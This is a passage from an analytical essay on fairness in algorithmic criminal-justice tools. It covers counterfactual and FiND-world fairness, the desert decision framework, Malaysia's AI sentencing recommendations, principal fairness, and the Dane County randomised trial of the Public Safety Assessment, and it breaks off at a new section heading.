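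Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for both versions of this man. A model meets this condition if it predicts 0.4 for both, but also if it predicts 0.5 for every defendant. Any prediction that depends only on things race does not affect is counterfactually fair, so a court could meet the condition by ignoring criminal records.

The FiND approach sets a target as well as a constraint. With white defendants as the reference group, ψ for this man is 0.4, and a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone fails because it estimates ψ badly. The approach does not require predictions for the two worlds to match. A model of the actual world may predict 0.6 for the man and a model of the FiND world 0.4, and the court should use the second.

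The choice of reference group is also normative. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker accept that several FiND worlds are equally valid. If non-white defendants are the reference group, white defendants gain two prior offences and the man's ψ is 0.6. A reference halfway between the groups gives 0.5. In simulations of credit applications, changing the reference group mainly moved everyone's predictions up or down and barely changed their ranking. Such a shift would not matter to a lender who funds the top-ranked half of applicants, but a court with a fixed cut-off of 0.45 would release the man under the white reference and jail him under either of the others.

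*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair. Its example is a model that predicts accident rates using a feature affected by severe visual impairment. The model violates counterfactual fairness, though few people would object to it. The strict FiND world has the same problem, since it removes every effect of the impairment on accidents.

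Bothmann and colleagues also define a looser version, in which some effects may remain if people judge them acceptable. In court, the most obvious example is the effect of race through the criminal record, which someone would keep if they think people should answer for their convictions, whatever led to them. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker favour the strict version because many laws forbid discrimination based on a protected attribute and, on their reading, these laws apply whichever path the effect takes.

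### Whether race can be a cause

Both approaches assume that race has effects. Some critics argue that race and sex cannot be causes, because a cause must be something one could in principle change, and nobody can change a person's race without changing anything else about them.

Kusner and colleagues answer that experiments on race do exist. Researchers can change the race an employer perceives, which is one aspect of race, by putting randomly chosen names on job applications. That is a good answer for hiring, where an employer may decide from a single document. It is less helpful for a criminal record, which may depend on where a person grew up as well as on what individual police officers saw.

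In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what race would have to be for us to imagine a Latina woman as non-Latina. Anyone who denies that races exist cannot assign her a different one. If race is a social construct, it arguably cannot be varied in a calculation separately from the injustice that gives the category its significance. They suggest that the only remaining option may be to treat race as a biological attribute, which many people who work on fairness would reject.

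Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker designed their algorithm to avoid this criticism. It never changes anyone's race. For the non-white man with six prior offences, it alters only his record and his outcome. They contrast it with fairadapt, a similar algorithm by Plečko and Meinshausen that sets everyone's protected attribute to the same baseline value.

This reply only partly succeeds. The designer no longer has to imagine the man as white, but still has to claim that race caused the groups' records to differ. Without that claim, the calculation gives only the record of a white defendant of the same age and rank. A critic could accept that description and still ask why a court should use it to sentence or detain anyone.

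### Checking a world that nobody can observe

The method assumes that its causal graph is correct, and Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker concede that this assumption may be optimistic and cannot be tested. They simulated 1,000 credit datasets in which they knew the right answer. With the correct graph, the algorithm reduced the average gap between men's and women's predictions from 11.2 percentage points to almost zero. They then let gender affect age in the simulated data while the algorithm still assumed that it did not. The original gap was now 17.2 points, and 3.6 points remained after the adjustment, compared with 5.6 points with fairadapt.

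The same mistake could easily occur with the Broward data. If police arrest non-white teenagers for conduct that they overlook in white teenagers, race affects the age at which people enter the file. Using a graph that treats age as independent of race would then leave part of the effect of race in the data.

The file also contains only people whom the police had arrested. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, warn that when the selection of cases is biased, an ordinary causal graph of the observed variables may not describe the data. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) shows that standard causal models, which assume that the unexplained variation in each variable is independent of that in the others, often cannot produce the correct counterfactuals.

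Even with the right graph, nobody can check an estimate of ψ against actual outcomes in the FiND world, because that world is hypothetical. Leininger and colleagues therefore propose an indirect test called appFiND. The test is to train a series of models on the actual data, each more strongly constrained to give both groups the same average prediction, and then evaluate them on the adjusted data. If the adjustment has worked, the more constrained models should predict the adjusted outcomes better.

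The test covered 83,808 mortgage applications in Wisconsin from 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. More pressure made the predictions slightly worse on the actual data but slightly better on the adjusted data, as it had in simulations where the FiND world was known. Models trained on the adjusted data also had nearly equal error rates for both groups.

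An adjustment must pass this test, but it can do so and still put individuals in the wrong order within each group, because the test shows only that the groups now have similar outcomes. Boustani and Bothmann (2026) found this problem in methods that adjust the outcome while bypassing a hidden intermediate variable. Such methods can remove the gap between groups without recovering what would have happened to each person. Boustani and Bothmann propose a model that infers the hidden variable from available proxies, and it improved the order in early tests, including one that ranked law-school applicants. In Broward County, actual offending is a hidden variable of this kind, because race may affect it and it affects arrests.

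*Privilege Scores*, which addresses uncertainty about individuals, defines a person's privilege score as the prediction for them in the actual world minus the prediction for them in the fair world, δ = π(x) − ψ(x<sub>F</sub>), where x<sub>F</sub> is the person's features in the fair world. For the man with 23 prior offences, the score is 0.83 − 0.30 = 0.53. A positive score is a disadvantage here because the model predicts a bad outcome. In lending, where the model predicts repayment, it would be an advantage.

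To find out how far the score could be due to chance, one repeats the whole procedure on many random resamples of the data and reports the range of results. The score also divides into two parts:

δ̂ = [π̂(x) − π̂(x̃)] + [π̂(x̃) − φ̂(x̃)].

Here x̃ is the person's adjusted features, π̂ is the model trained on the actual data and φ̂ is the model trained on the adjusted data. The first bracket is the effect of changing the person's record, which one can divide further among the separate paths from race. The second is mainly the effect of retraining the model. Separating the two effects would be useful to a defendant, since an objection to a particular conviction differs from an objection to how the model weighs convictions in general. The range of results allows for error in the graph only if the designer also re-estimates the graph from each resample.

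*FairPFN*, a model published in 2025, learned from synthetic datasets to remove the effects of protected attributes without needing a causal graph of the case at hand. The designer doesn't have to draw a graph, but a court then has no causal arrows to examine or dispute. People may also disagree about the arrows in good faith. Jose M. Álvarez, in work that Blue Noise's *Daily read* (2026) summarises, models how people with different causal graphs of the same system judge its fairness differently. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each compute a different ψ for the same defendant, and nobody could tell from court records which was right.

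### Acting on a risk that does not hold

The FiND world would end the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe by assuming away the difference in outcome rates that causes the error rates to conflict. Leininger and colleagues point out that when both groups have the same rate of the outcome, a model can equalise false positives, false negatives and the accuracy of high scores at the same time. They justify the equal rates by presuming that any actual difference comes entirely from historical discrimination and the way the data were collected. This presumption is close to Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal".

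A court has to act in the actual world, however, and Bothmann and colleagues concede that a fair-world prediction would understate a person's risk of conviction there. If the original model is right about the 63-year-old, about 83 out of 100 such men would be arrested again within two years, but a court that used the adjusted figure would release them expecting only 30 to be arrested.

How much this matters depends on how race raised the original figure. If police were more likely to arrest non-white people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 83 and 30 reflects additional arrests rather than additional crime, and the lower figure may be closer to the true rate of reoffending. If race raised the figure through poverty or bad schools, the additional crimes are real and have victims, but the adjustment removes them from the figure too.

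Leininger and colleagues defend the adjustment by appealing to substantive equality, the principle that institutions should actively correct historical disadvantages and not merely avoid adding to them. This is a serious reason to accept some harm from the adjustment, and for a mortgage the bank or the state could cover the losses. In a bail case the harm may fall on the victim of a new crime, who did nothing to create the disadvantage and may well live in the same neighbourhood as the defendant.

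A court can use both figures. A judge could reject 0.83 as grounds for jailing the 63-year-old, because part of that number is due to his race or to the race of others in the data, and still use it to decide how much supervision or help he should have after release.

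## Predicting the deserved decision from past decisions

Desert is also latent when the record does not determine what an offender deserves. In that case, w = z for a court that cares only about desert, where z is now the deserved sentence. Courts record only the sentences that judges impose, so those are the only labels available.

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, contrasts sentencing with weather forecasting. A model can learn which conditions bring rain because weather records show whether it rained, regardless of what anyone predicted. Sentencing records show what earlier judges decided, but not whether the sentence was deserved. Thomsen, a philosopher who favours automated sentencing in principle, calls training on them a dead end.

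### What past sentences record

Suppose a theft deserves six months in prison, and three judges would give 4, 10 and 16 months for it. A model trained on many such cases predicts 10. The judges are off by 5.3 months on average and the model by 4, so the model improves on them somewhat by removing their disagreement. But it can't remove the four months by which they are too harsh as a group, and training it on more cases would only make its estimate of 10 months more precise.

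The model that predicted New York bail judges' decisions outperformed the judges in much the same way. The researchers could tell only because they could measure errors separately, using missed court dates, and no such measure exists for what a defendant deserves.

Thomsen believes that the shared error is large and that courts punish too much, often dramatically, whether one justifies punishment by deterrence or by the main theories in which desert limits severity. If so, a model trained on their sentences would reproduce the injustice more consistently. Someone who thinks that courts get sentences right on average will reject this, and may regard ten months as a good estimate. The records would look the same either way, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

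Past sentences also serve aims other than desert. A judge who thinks the theft deserves eight months may add two to deter other thieves, and the recorded sentence will be ten months. Even if judges made no mistakes, a model trained on their sentences would estimate the combination of desert and these other aims, f(v, z), rather than desert alone.

### The desert decision framework

*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, by the statisticians Ping Zhang, Naiwen Ying and Wang Miao, offers a way to recover deserved decisions from biased ones. It deals with yes-or-no decisions and uses four quantities:

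- Y is the decision in the records. It is 1 if the decision was favourable, such as a community sentence instead of prison, and 0 if it was not.
- Y\* is the desert decision, the one the person deserved.
- τ(V) is the probability that Y\* = 1 for someone with legitimate features V.
- θ is the probability that Y and Y\* differ, which measures the degree of unfairness.

Most methods for fair machine learning predict Y and add a constraint on how the model treats different groups. Zhang and colleagues propose predicting Y\* with τ(V), which doesn't depend on group membership. To estimate it without ever observing Y\*, they make three assumptions about an advantaged and a disadvantaged group:

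1. Among people with the same legitimate features, desert does not depend on the group. This does not define desert, since a coin toss would also satisfy it.
2. Errors run in one direction in each group. Decision-makers may deny members of the disadvantaged group a favourable decision they deserve, but never give them one they do not deserve. For the advantaged group, the reverse holds.
3. One of the legitimate features affects what people deserve but not how often bias changes the decision. This is the auxiliary variable, Z (unrelated to the latent quantity z).

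### A worked example

Suppose a court has sentenced 400 thieves, 100 in each of four categories. The auxiliary variable is whether the thief repaid the victim before trial. These are the numbers who received community sentences:

| | Did not repay | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 30 | 60 |
| Advantaged group | 52 | 84 |

In the disadvantaged group, bias only takes away deserved community sentences, and it takes away the same share of them whether or not the thief repaid. Since 60 is twice 30, the share who deserve a community sentence must be twice as high among thieves who repaid as among those who didn't.

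In the advantaged group, bias only spares people who deserve prison. The court imprisoned 48 of those who did not repay and 16 of those who did, so prison must be deserved three times as often without repayment. If τ₀ is the share of non-repayers who deserve a community sentence and τ₁ the share of repayers, then

τ₁ = 2τ₀ and 1 − τ₀ = 3(1 − τ₁).

The only solution is τ₀ = 0.4 and τ₁ = 0.8. The court therefore denied a community sentence to a quarter of the disadvantaged thieves who deserved one (10 of 40 and 20 of 80). It also spared a fifth of the advantaged thieves who deserved prison (12 of 60 and 4 of 20). That makes 46 wrong decisions out of 400, so θ is 11.5%.

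The general solution uses the same reasoning. Let α be the share of deserved favourable decisions that the disadvantaged group loses, β the share of deserved unfavourable decisions that the advantaged group escapes, and μ the observed rate of favourable decisions. The first subscript of μ is 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the advantaged group, and the second is the value of Z. Then

μ₀z = τz(1 − α) and μ₁z = β + τz(1 − β), for z = 0 and 1.

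These are four equations with four unknowns, and for the deserved rates they give

τz = μ₀z(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) / [μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁)].

A model trained without the group variable on the court's decisions would predict a community sentence for 41% of thieves who did not repay and 72% of those who did. The first figure is nearly right only because the two biases happen to cancel. The second is eight percentage points too low.

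Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew whether each person deserved the favourable decision. In samples of 4,000, their method ranked a random deserving person above a random undeserving one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on the recorded decisions. The ordinary model was better at predicting the recorded decisions, at 77% compared with 61%.

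### A standard that every judge shares

The method cannot detect an error that judges make about everyone. Suppose that 50% of the thieves who did not repay truly deserve a community sentence, as do all of those who repaid, but by custom judges send a fifth of these deserving thieves to prison. Before the other biases are added, 40% of the first group and 80% of the second would then get community sentences. If the same biases as before are added to this custom, the four numbers in the table are unchanged, and the method again gives 0.4 and 0.8.

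So the method estimates what judges would do if they treated both groups alike. This is what defendants deserve only if the judges' common standard is right. The second assumption rules out the problem, because under it nobody in the advantaged group receives an undeserved prison sentence. Zhang and colleagues provide a formula for relaxing this assumption, and in the example it gives the correct answer of 50% and 100%. But the formula requires the rate of undeserved prison sentences in the advantaged group, which the court's records do not contain.

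### Résumés with Black and white names

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a hiring experiment that the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. The economists had answered newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a Black- or white-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The auxiliary variable was résumé quality, which the economists had raised in some cases by adding experience, honours or skills.

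The estimate of θ was 1.6%, or about 78 résumés, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85% to 2.4%. This adds little to the simple comparison of callback rates, which differed by 3.2 percentage points. When names are assigned at random and each kind appears on half the résumés, the first two assumptions make θ exactly half the gap between the groups. The same was true in the example of the thieves, where the gap was 23 points and θ was 11.5%.

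The auxiliary variable is needed to locate the errors. The estimate of β was close to zero for almost every résumé, so employers rarely favoured white applicants beyond what they deserved. The estimate of α was also near zero for most résumés, but it was around 0.6 for a cluster of 100 to 200, nearly all for sales representative jobs. By this estimate, Black applicants for those jobs lost about six in ten of the callbacks they deserved.

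The researchers then used the estimated τ to choose as many résumés as employers had called back. An ordinary model trained on the callbacks, with access to the names, rejected 65% of the Black-named résumés that this rule chose. Leaving the names out reduced this share to 34%.

When β is zero, τ equals the callback rate for white names with the same features, so for most of these jobs an applicant deserved a callback if a white applicant would have received one. That standard is sensible for job interviews, but in court it would mean that everyone deserves whatever judges have been giving white offenders. The COMPAS adjustment required the same choice of reference group.

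### Conditions for using the method in sentencing

Race is not randomly assigned to defendants in court, as it was to applicants in the hiring experiment. The legitimate features would therefore have to include everything relevant that differs between the groups, and federal drug data lack even the quantity of the drug. The features would also have to be free of bias. If bias leads a judge to refuse to treat a Black defendant as a courier, the higher offence level becomes part of V, and the method uses it as a legitimate feature when estimating what the defendant deserves.

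The method assumes that errors within each group run in one direction, but judges who disagree with one another will sometimes be too lenient to a member of the disadvantaged group. The method tolerates a few such errors, but when 10% of the simulated decisions it assumes are correct were wrong, the 95% confidence intervals for θ contained the true value only 84% of the time.

A suitable auxiliary variable would be the hardest thing to find. One candidate is the laboratory-measured weight of the drugs, since a larger amount deserves more punishment whoever carried it. But using the weight may break the third assumption, because bias could vary with it. A prejudiced judge may have much less room to act on the prejudice when the amount is tiny or enormous than when it is in between.

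The records can sometimes show that the assumptions are false. If they hold, the advantaged group receives favourable decisions at least as often as the other group at each value of the auxiliary variable, and a change in that variable moves both groups' rates in the same direction. Data can meet both conditions even when the assumptions are wrong, as in the example with the custom of harsh sentences. The method handles only yes-or-no decisions, so it does not yet cover sentences of different lengths, though Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension.

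### Sentence recommendations in Malaysia

Malaysia has been using a tool that predicts sentences directly from past sentences, without distinguishing what offenders deserved from what judges imposed. The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, announced it in January 2020. Davidson (2020) reported in *Sarawak and Sabah courts to use AI to guide sentencing* that David Wong, then the states' chief judge, wanted it to narrow the differences between judges' sentences. The state-owned firm Sarawak Information Systems developed it with the judiciary, and a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu first used it that February.

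Chandran (2022) reports in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* that the firm trained the tool on cases from 2014 to 2019 and removed race from the variables. Liew writes in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that the courts began with drug possession in Sabah and with rape and sexual assault in Sarawak because those offences had the most data. After a conviction or guilty plea, the magistrate enters facts about the case, and the tool shows the outcomes of similar cases. In The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022), a Sabah lawyer gave the example of a 24-year-old defendant with two children, for whom the screen might show that 80% of such people received a fine and a prison term within a certain range.

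A magistrate may find that description of practice useful. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Mohd Nizam (2021) defends a similar tool for New Zealand, which would show judges how their colleagues had treated similar cases. It would not be meant to reproduce moral reasoning. Mohd Nizam sees efficiency as its main benefit and doubts that consistency is a good reason to adopt it.

The problem arises when the tool turns the statement into a recommendation. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), its inputs include age, occupation, marital status and nationality. If past judges were lenient with people who would otherwise lose their jobs, the tool will recommend harsher sentences for the unemployed, although being out of work does not make anyone more blameworthy. Liew's list of inputs includes past acquittals, while the Oxford list has the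 prior criminal record instead, which makes more sense. Removing race does not correct the sentences themselves, as the example of the thieves showed.

Some inputs are also coarse. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) notes that in rape cases the tool records whether the victim suffered psychological distress only as yes or no. A lawyer quoted in The Star doubts that the tool could distinguish someone who stole milk powder for a starving child from someone who stole a phone to sell.

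### How magistrates have used the tool

The recommendations are not binding, and magistrates often depart from them. Chandran cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the tool in a third of cases. Some reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating factors, and others increased it as a stronger deterrent.

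In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), a man was sentenced for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. A sentencing tool suggested 10 months, but the magistrate added two more to deter other offenders, so a model that learned from the 12-month sentence would not be learning what he deserved. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. An appeal could provide a second opinion on what someone deserved, but a designer can learn very little from a reduction without reasons.

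Five years later, in *Sukerdi bin Damit*, a man with 0.07 grams received the 10 months that the tool recommended and appealed the sentence as excessive. The High Court upheld it because the magistrate had considered everything relevant. The tool had recommended the same sentence in the earlier case for one-seventh of the amount, though the two men may have differed in other respects.

If magistrates follow the tool and the developers add the new cases, the database will fill with sentences the tool suggested, which will appear to confirm its earlier averages. If the developers add no new cases, the recommendations will still reflect sentences from 2014 to 2019 even as opinions about drugs or sexual violence change. One Sarawak lawyer told The Star that the data needed more frequent updates.

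### The legal challenge and the tool's present status

Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, argued that the tool was unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code makes no provision for it, and he appealed after a magistrate followed the tool's recommendation in a minor drug case. According to SAYS's *A Malaysian court just sentenced 2 drug accused using artificial intelligence*, Wong had expected a challenge and said that only a court test would show whether the tool was constitutional. None of the three decisions that the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes appears to settle the question.

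Wong had also promised to disclose the algorithm, but in 2022 neither lawyers nor the public had access to the system. A defence lawyer cannot argue that the past cases were different without seeing which ones the tool counted as similar.

In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would introduce the tool in Peninsular Malaysia in phases, starting with 20 offences, eight of them traffic offences. The recommendations came from past cases in Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur would learn how courts on Borneo had sentenced. Trials of the tool in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam ended in April 2022.

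Accounts differ on whether the tool was then introduced in peninsular Malaysia. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes a gradual introduction there. But Malay Mail (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, said judges in Sabah and Sarawak were using the tool while the judiciary was still exploring its use on the peninsula. His account is later and comes from inside the courts.

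As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings. The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require testing and human oversight of high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The plans published by July did not mention criminal procedure.

### Whether a sentence has a right answer

All of this assumes that there is a deserved sentence to estimate. Thomsen argues that there is, and that a well-designed program would come closer to it than judges do, because people are inconsistent and bad at weighing many factors at once. But the program Thomsen has in mind would not learn from past sentences. Its designers would write it by hand from a theory of just sentencing that states which features of a case matter and how much. Judges would still decide questions such as whether mitigating circumstances exist. The result would resemble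 the federal sentencing table more than the Malaysian tool.

A sceptic may object that sentencing has no right answers because ethics has none. Thomsen replies that there could then be no moral objection to the program either. This reply works against someone who denies all moral truth, but not against the more moderate view that desert is imprecise. Perhaps a burglary clearly deserves more than a day in prison and less than ten years, but nothing makes 14 months more deserved than 15. Y\* is then undefined for many people. A model could still be wrong by recommending a sentence outside the range, and a court that uses desert only as an upper limit would need to know only the top of the range. Zhang and colleagues expect some readers to find the desert decision metaphysical or unverifiable, and defend it as helpful for understanding fairness and developing useful methods.

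Others accept that right answers exist but point out that experts disagree about them. Thomsen proposes averaging the rival theories, weighted by how likely each is to be true. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and imply sentences of 30, 180 and 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days, which matches none of the three.

That average is the best compromise only if the harm of an error grows with the square of its size. Thomsen describes it as the result when harm grows in proportion to the error, but on that assumption the best compromise is 135 days. If each day too many is also twice as bad as each day too few, the best compromise is 30 days. Thomsen recognises that many theories treat excessive punishment as worse, and that this could change the result greatly. A designer could not learn from any sentencing record which of these measures of harm to use,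 or whether the first theory deserves a weight of 45%.

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao avoids the problem by comparing computers with present courts rather than with an ideal. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that we cannot call a change an improvement without knowing what it should bring us closer to. Chiao is partly right, as the example of the three judges who would give 4, 10 and 16 months shows. If the thefts are alike, giving everyone ten months never increases the average error, whatever the deserved sentence is, provided that each extra month of error is at least as bad as the one before. But if the judge who would give four months had noticed that the thief was feeding a child, giving ten months would ignore a good reason for a shorter sentence. We need at least a partial theory of what people deserve to tell noise from good reasons.

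Studies of newer systems have the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But the study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, and a model can match that average perfectly and still be as harsh as the judges.

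The chapter proposes asking instead whether a human or a machine is better able to make a legitimate decision. Simon Chesterman, a law professor whom Chandran interviewed, also holds that legitimacy depends on how a court reaches its decision as well as on accuracy. On that view, it might be wrong to use a program for sentencing even if it always found the deserved sentence.

Thomsen worries most about politicians controlling the theory behind the program. Voters and politicians in many countries have pushed for harsher punishment, and judges have used their discretion to soften it. Under political control, the program could be at least as severe as current law and leave judges no way to moderate it. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory and yet something we should not attempt. In Malaysia, though, judges have also used their discretion to punish more harshly,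 as in *Denis*. In a 2021 assault case, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800.

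## The Dane County bail trial: what release or detention would change

A court jails someone before trial to change what that person does, so the size of that change matters. The New York studies estimated only what defendants would do if released. Two defendants can be equally likely to commit a crime after release but respond very differently to detention. A court that cares about this difference needs to estimate a latent quantity z that includes both what a person would do if released and what the same person would do if detained.

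*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) sorts people into four types by these two potential outcomes. In its example, the outcome is a new crime before the case ends.

- Safe people would not commit one either way.
- Preventable cases would commit one only if released.
- Dangerous people would commit one either way.
- Backlash cases would commit one only if detained.

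The last two types are possible even though jail prevents most crimes, because some people do commit crimes in jail. In many datasets, "detention" also means only that a judge asked for bail money, and many defendants pay it and go home. Someone who borrows to post bail might then steal to repay the loan.

### Equal risk, different types

Suppose a model trained on released defendants gives two men, Ames and Bell, the same 60% risk of a new crime. These are the chances that each man belongs to each type (neither is a backlash case):

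| | Safe | Preventable | Dangerous | Risk if released | Risk if detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 40% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Bell | 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Detention lowers Ames's risk by 60 percentage points and Bell's by 10. Even a perfectly accurate score for risk after release would be the same for both.

Imai and Jiang build a standard of fairness on the types. Statisticians call a set of people with the same pair of potential outcomes a principal stratum, hence the name principal fairness. A judge's decisions meet the standard if, among people of the same type, the chance of detention does not depend on a protected attribute such as race. With D for the decision, R for the type and A for the attribute,

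Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R).

Their example has two groups of 500 people:

| Type | Detained in group A | Detained in group B | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Safe | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The judge detains people of the same type at the same rate in both groups, yet detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B overall. The measure that Arnold and colleagues used in New York compares people by what they would do if released, and it would also show a disparity. Among those who would offend if released, the judge detains 66% of group A and 62% of group B. This gap arises because a larger share of these people are dangerous in group A, and the judge detains dangerous people more often than preventable ones. If nobody could offend in detention, there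 would be no dangerous or backlash types, and comparing people by type would be the same as comparing them by what they would do if released.

Principal fairness does not limit how harshly a judge treats any type, so a judge who jailed every safe person of every race would satisfy it. It also applies only to groups, not to individuals. Imai and Jiang give an example in which a rule detains members of one group when some feature exceeds 0.8 and members of the other when it exceeds 0.4. The feature tends to be higher in the first group, so the rule detains 36% of every type in both groups and is principally fair. But the rule releases a person with a value of 0.6 in the first group and detains a person with the same value in the second, which counterfactual fairness would forbid.

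### The Public Safety Assessment

Many American courts give judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists funded by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures produced it from past data. It uses age and criminal history, including earlier missed court dates, but not race or sex. From these it computes three scores:

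- the risk of failure to appear, from 1 to 6;
- the risk of a new crime, from 1 to 6;
- a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. Much like the federal sentencing table, it is a matrix, with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-crime score along the other. The violence flag and the type of charge also affect the recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the mildest recommendation is a signature bond, for which the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing. Harsher recommendations require increasing amounts of cash, and the harshest adds the strictest conditions of release.

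The scores estimate z, and the matrix serves as both f and s. Officials adjust the matrix to local resources and to how much misconduct they will tolerate, so two counties can give the same person the same scores but different recommendations. All three scores concern what people do after release, so the PSA would not distinguish Ames from Bell.

### A trial by case number

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues tested the PSA in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the test as the first randomised trial of how such scores affect real judges' decisions. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the number. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind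 them only if the case number ended in an even digit.

In both halves of the trial, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or past. The judge was free to ignore the PSA.

The two main analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, put this at about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their counts give the following comparison:

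| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges who saw the printout agreed with it somewhat more often, but they did not require cash from more people. The PSA therefore seems to have slightly changed who had to pay, and the next question is whether the judges made better decisions.

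### Counting errors that nobody sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a false negative if the person then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail as a false positive if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, the records show every false negative but no false positives.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in false positives without seeing any of them. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of the defendants in the half without the PSA got a signature bond and committed no new crime. In the half with the PSA, 53.1% did. Nobody knows what share of all defendants would have committed no crime on a signature bond, but apart from chance it must be the same in both halves. If judges with the PSA correctly spared 0.7 percentage points more of the defendants from cash bail,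 they must have demanded it unnecessarily from 0.7 points fewer. In symbols, let p₀₀ be the share of defendants who are harmless and get a signature bond, and p₀₁ the share who are harmless and have to post cash. Then

p₀₁ (with PSA) − p₀₁ (without) = p₀₀ (without) − p₀₀ (with).

False negatives fell too, from 22.4% to 21.3%, so the total error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the PSA. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The more careful estimates by Ben-Michael and colleagues show no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, though a small benefit or harm remains possible.

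They also looked at when judges should see the PSA. The best simple rule they found shows it only when the scores for missing court and new crime are fairly high and the violence flag is on. Even this rule would lower the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point.

The share of people who missed court was 29% in the version of the data that Imai and colleagues analysed and 18% in the updated version that Ben-Michael and colleagues used, so results for that outcome are less reliable. Danser, Greiner and colleagues later reported to the county on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). Their report should take precedence wherever it differs from the interim analyses.

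Dane County ended randomization before the trial's results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The researchers had planned to follow each defendant for two years, so many outcomes had not yet occurred by then.

### Estimating the types

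Comparing error rates requires only one potential outcome, what each person would do on a signature bond. Imai and colleagues also tried to estimate the types, using cash bail in place of detention. They assumed that a stricter decision never causes misconduct, which rules out backlash cases. They also assumed that, among defendants with the same recorded features and the same access to the PSA, the judge's decision was unrelated to how they would behave.

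On these assumptions, we can find the share of each type by subtraction. Suppose that among 100 similar defendants, 33 would miss court on a signature bond and 20 would still miss it if they had to post more than $1,000. Then 67 are safe, 13 are preventable and 20 would miss court whatever the judge did. These are the overall shares that Imai and colleagues estimated for missed court dates. A risk score counts all 33 as reasons for bail, even though 20 of them would miss court anyway.

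The second assumption is doubtful, because judges heard about defendants' jobs and families, which the data do not record. When Imai and colleagues allowed for such hidden information, most results changed little, but those for women became very uncertain. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the types out, but this meant ignoring whether cash bail would have prevented anything.

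The types can also be used to test principal fairness. Among men of the same type, the PSA had no significant effect on the difference in how judges treated white and non-white defendants. It seems to have widened an existing gap between the sexes. Judges with the PSA appeared more lenient towards women of every type, and stricter towards men who might commit a violent crime. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and only about a fifth of the defendants were women.

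### The score alone, and a language model

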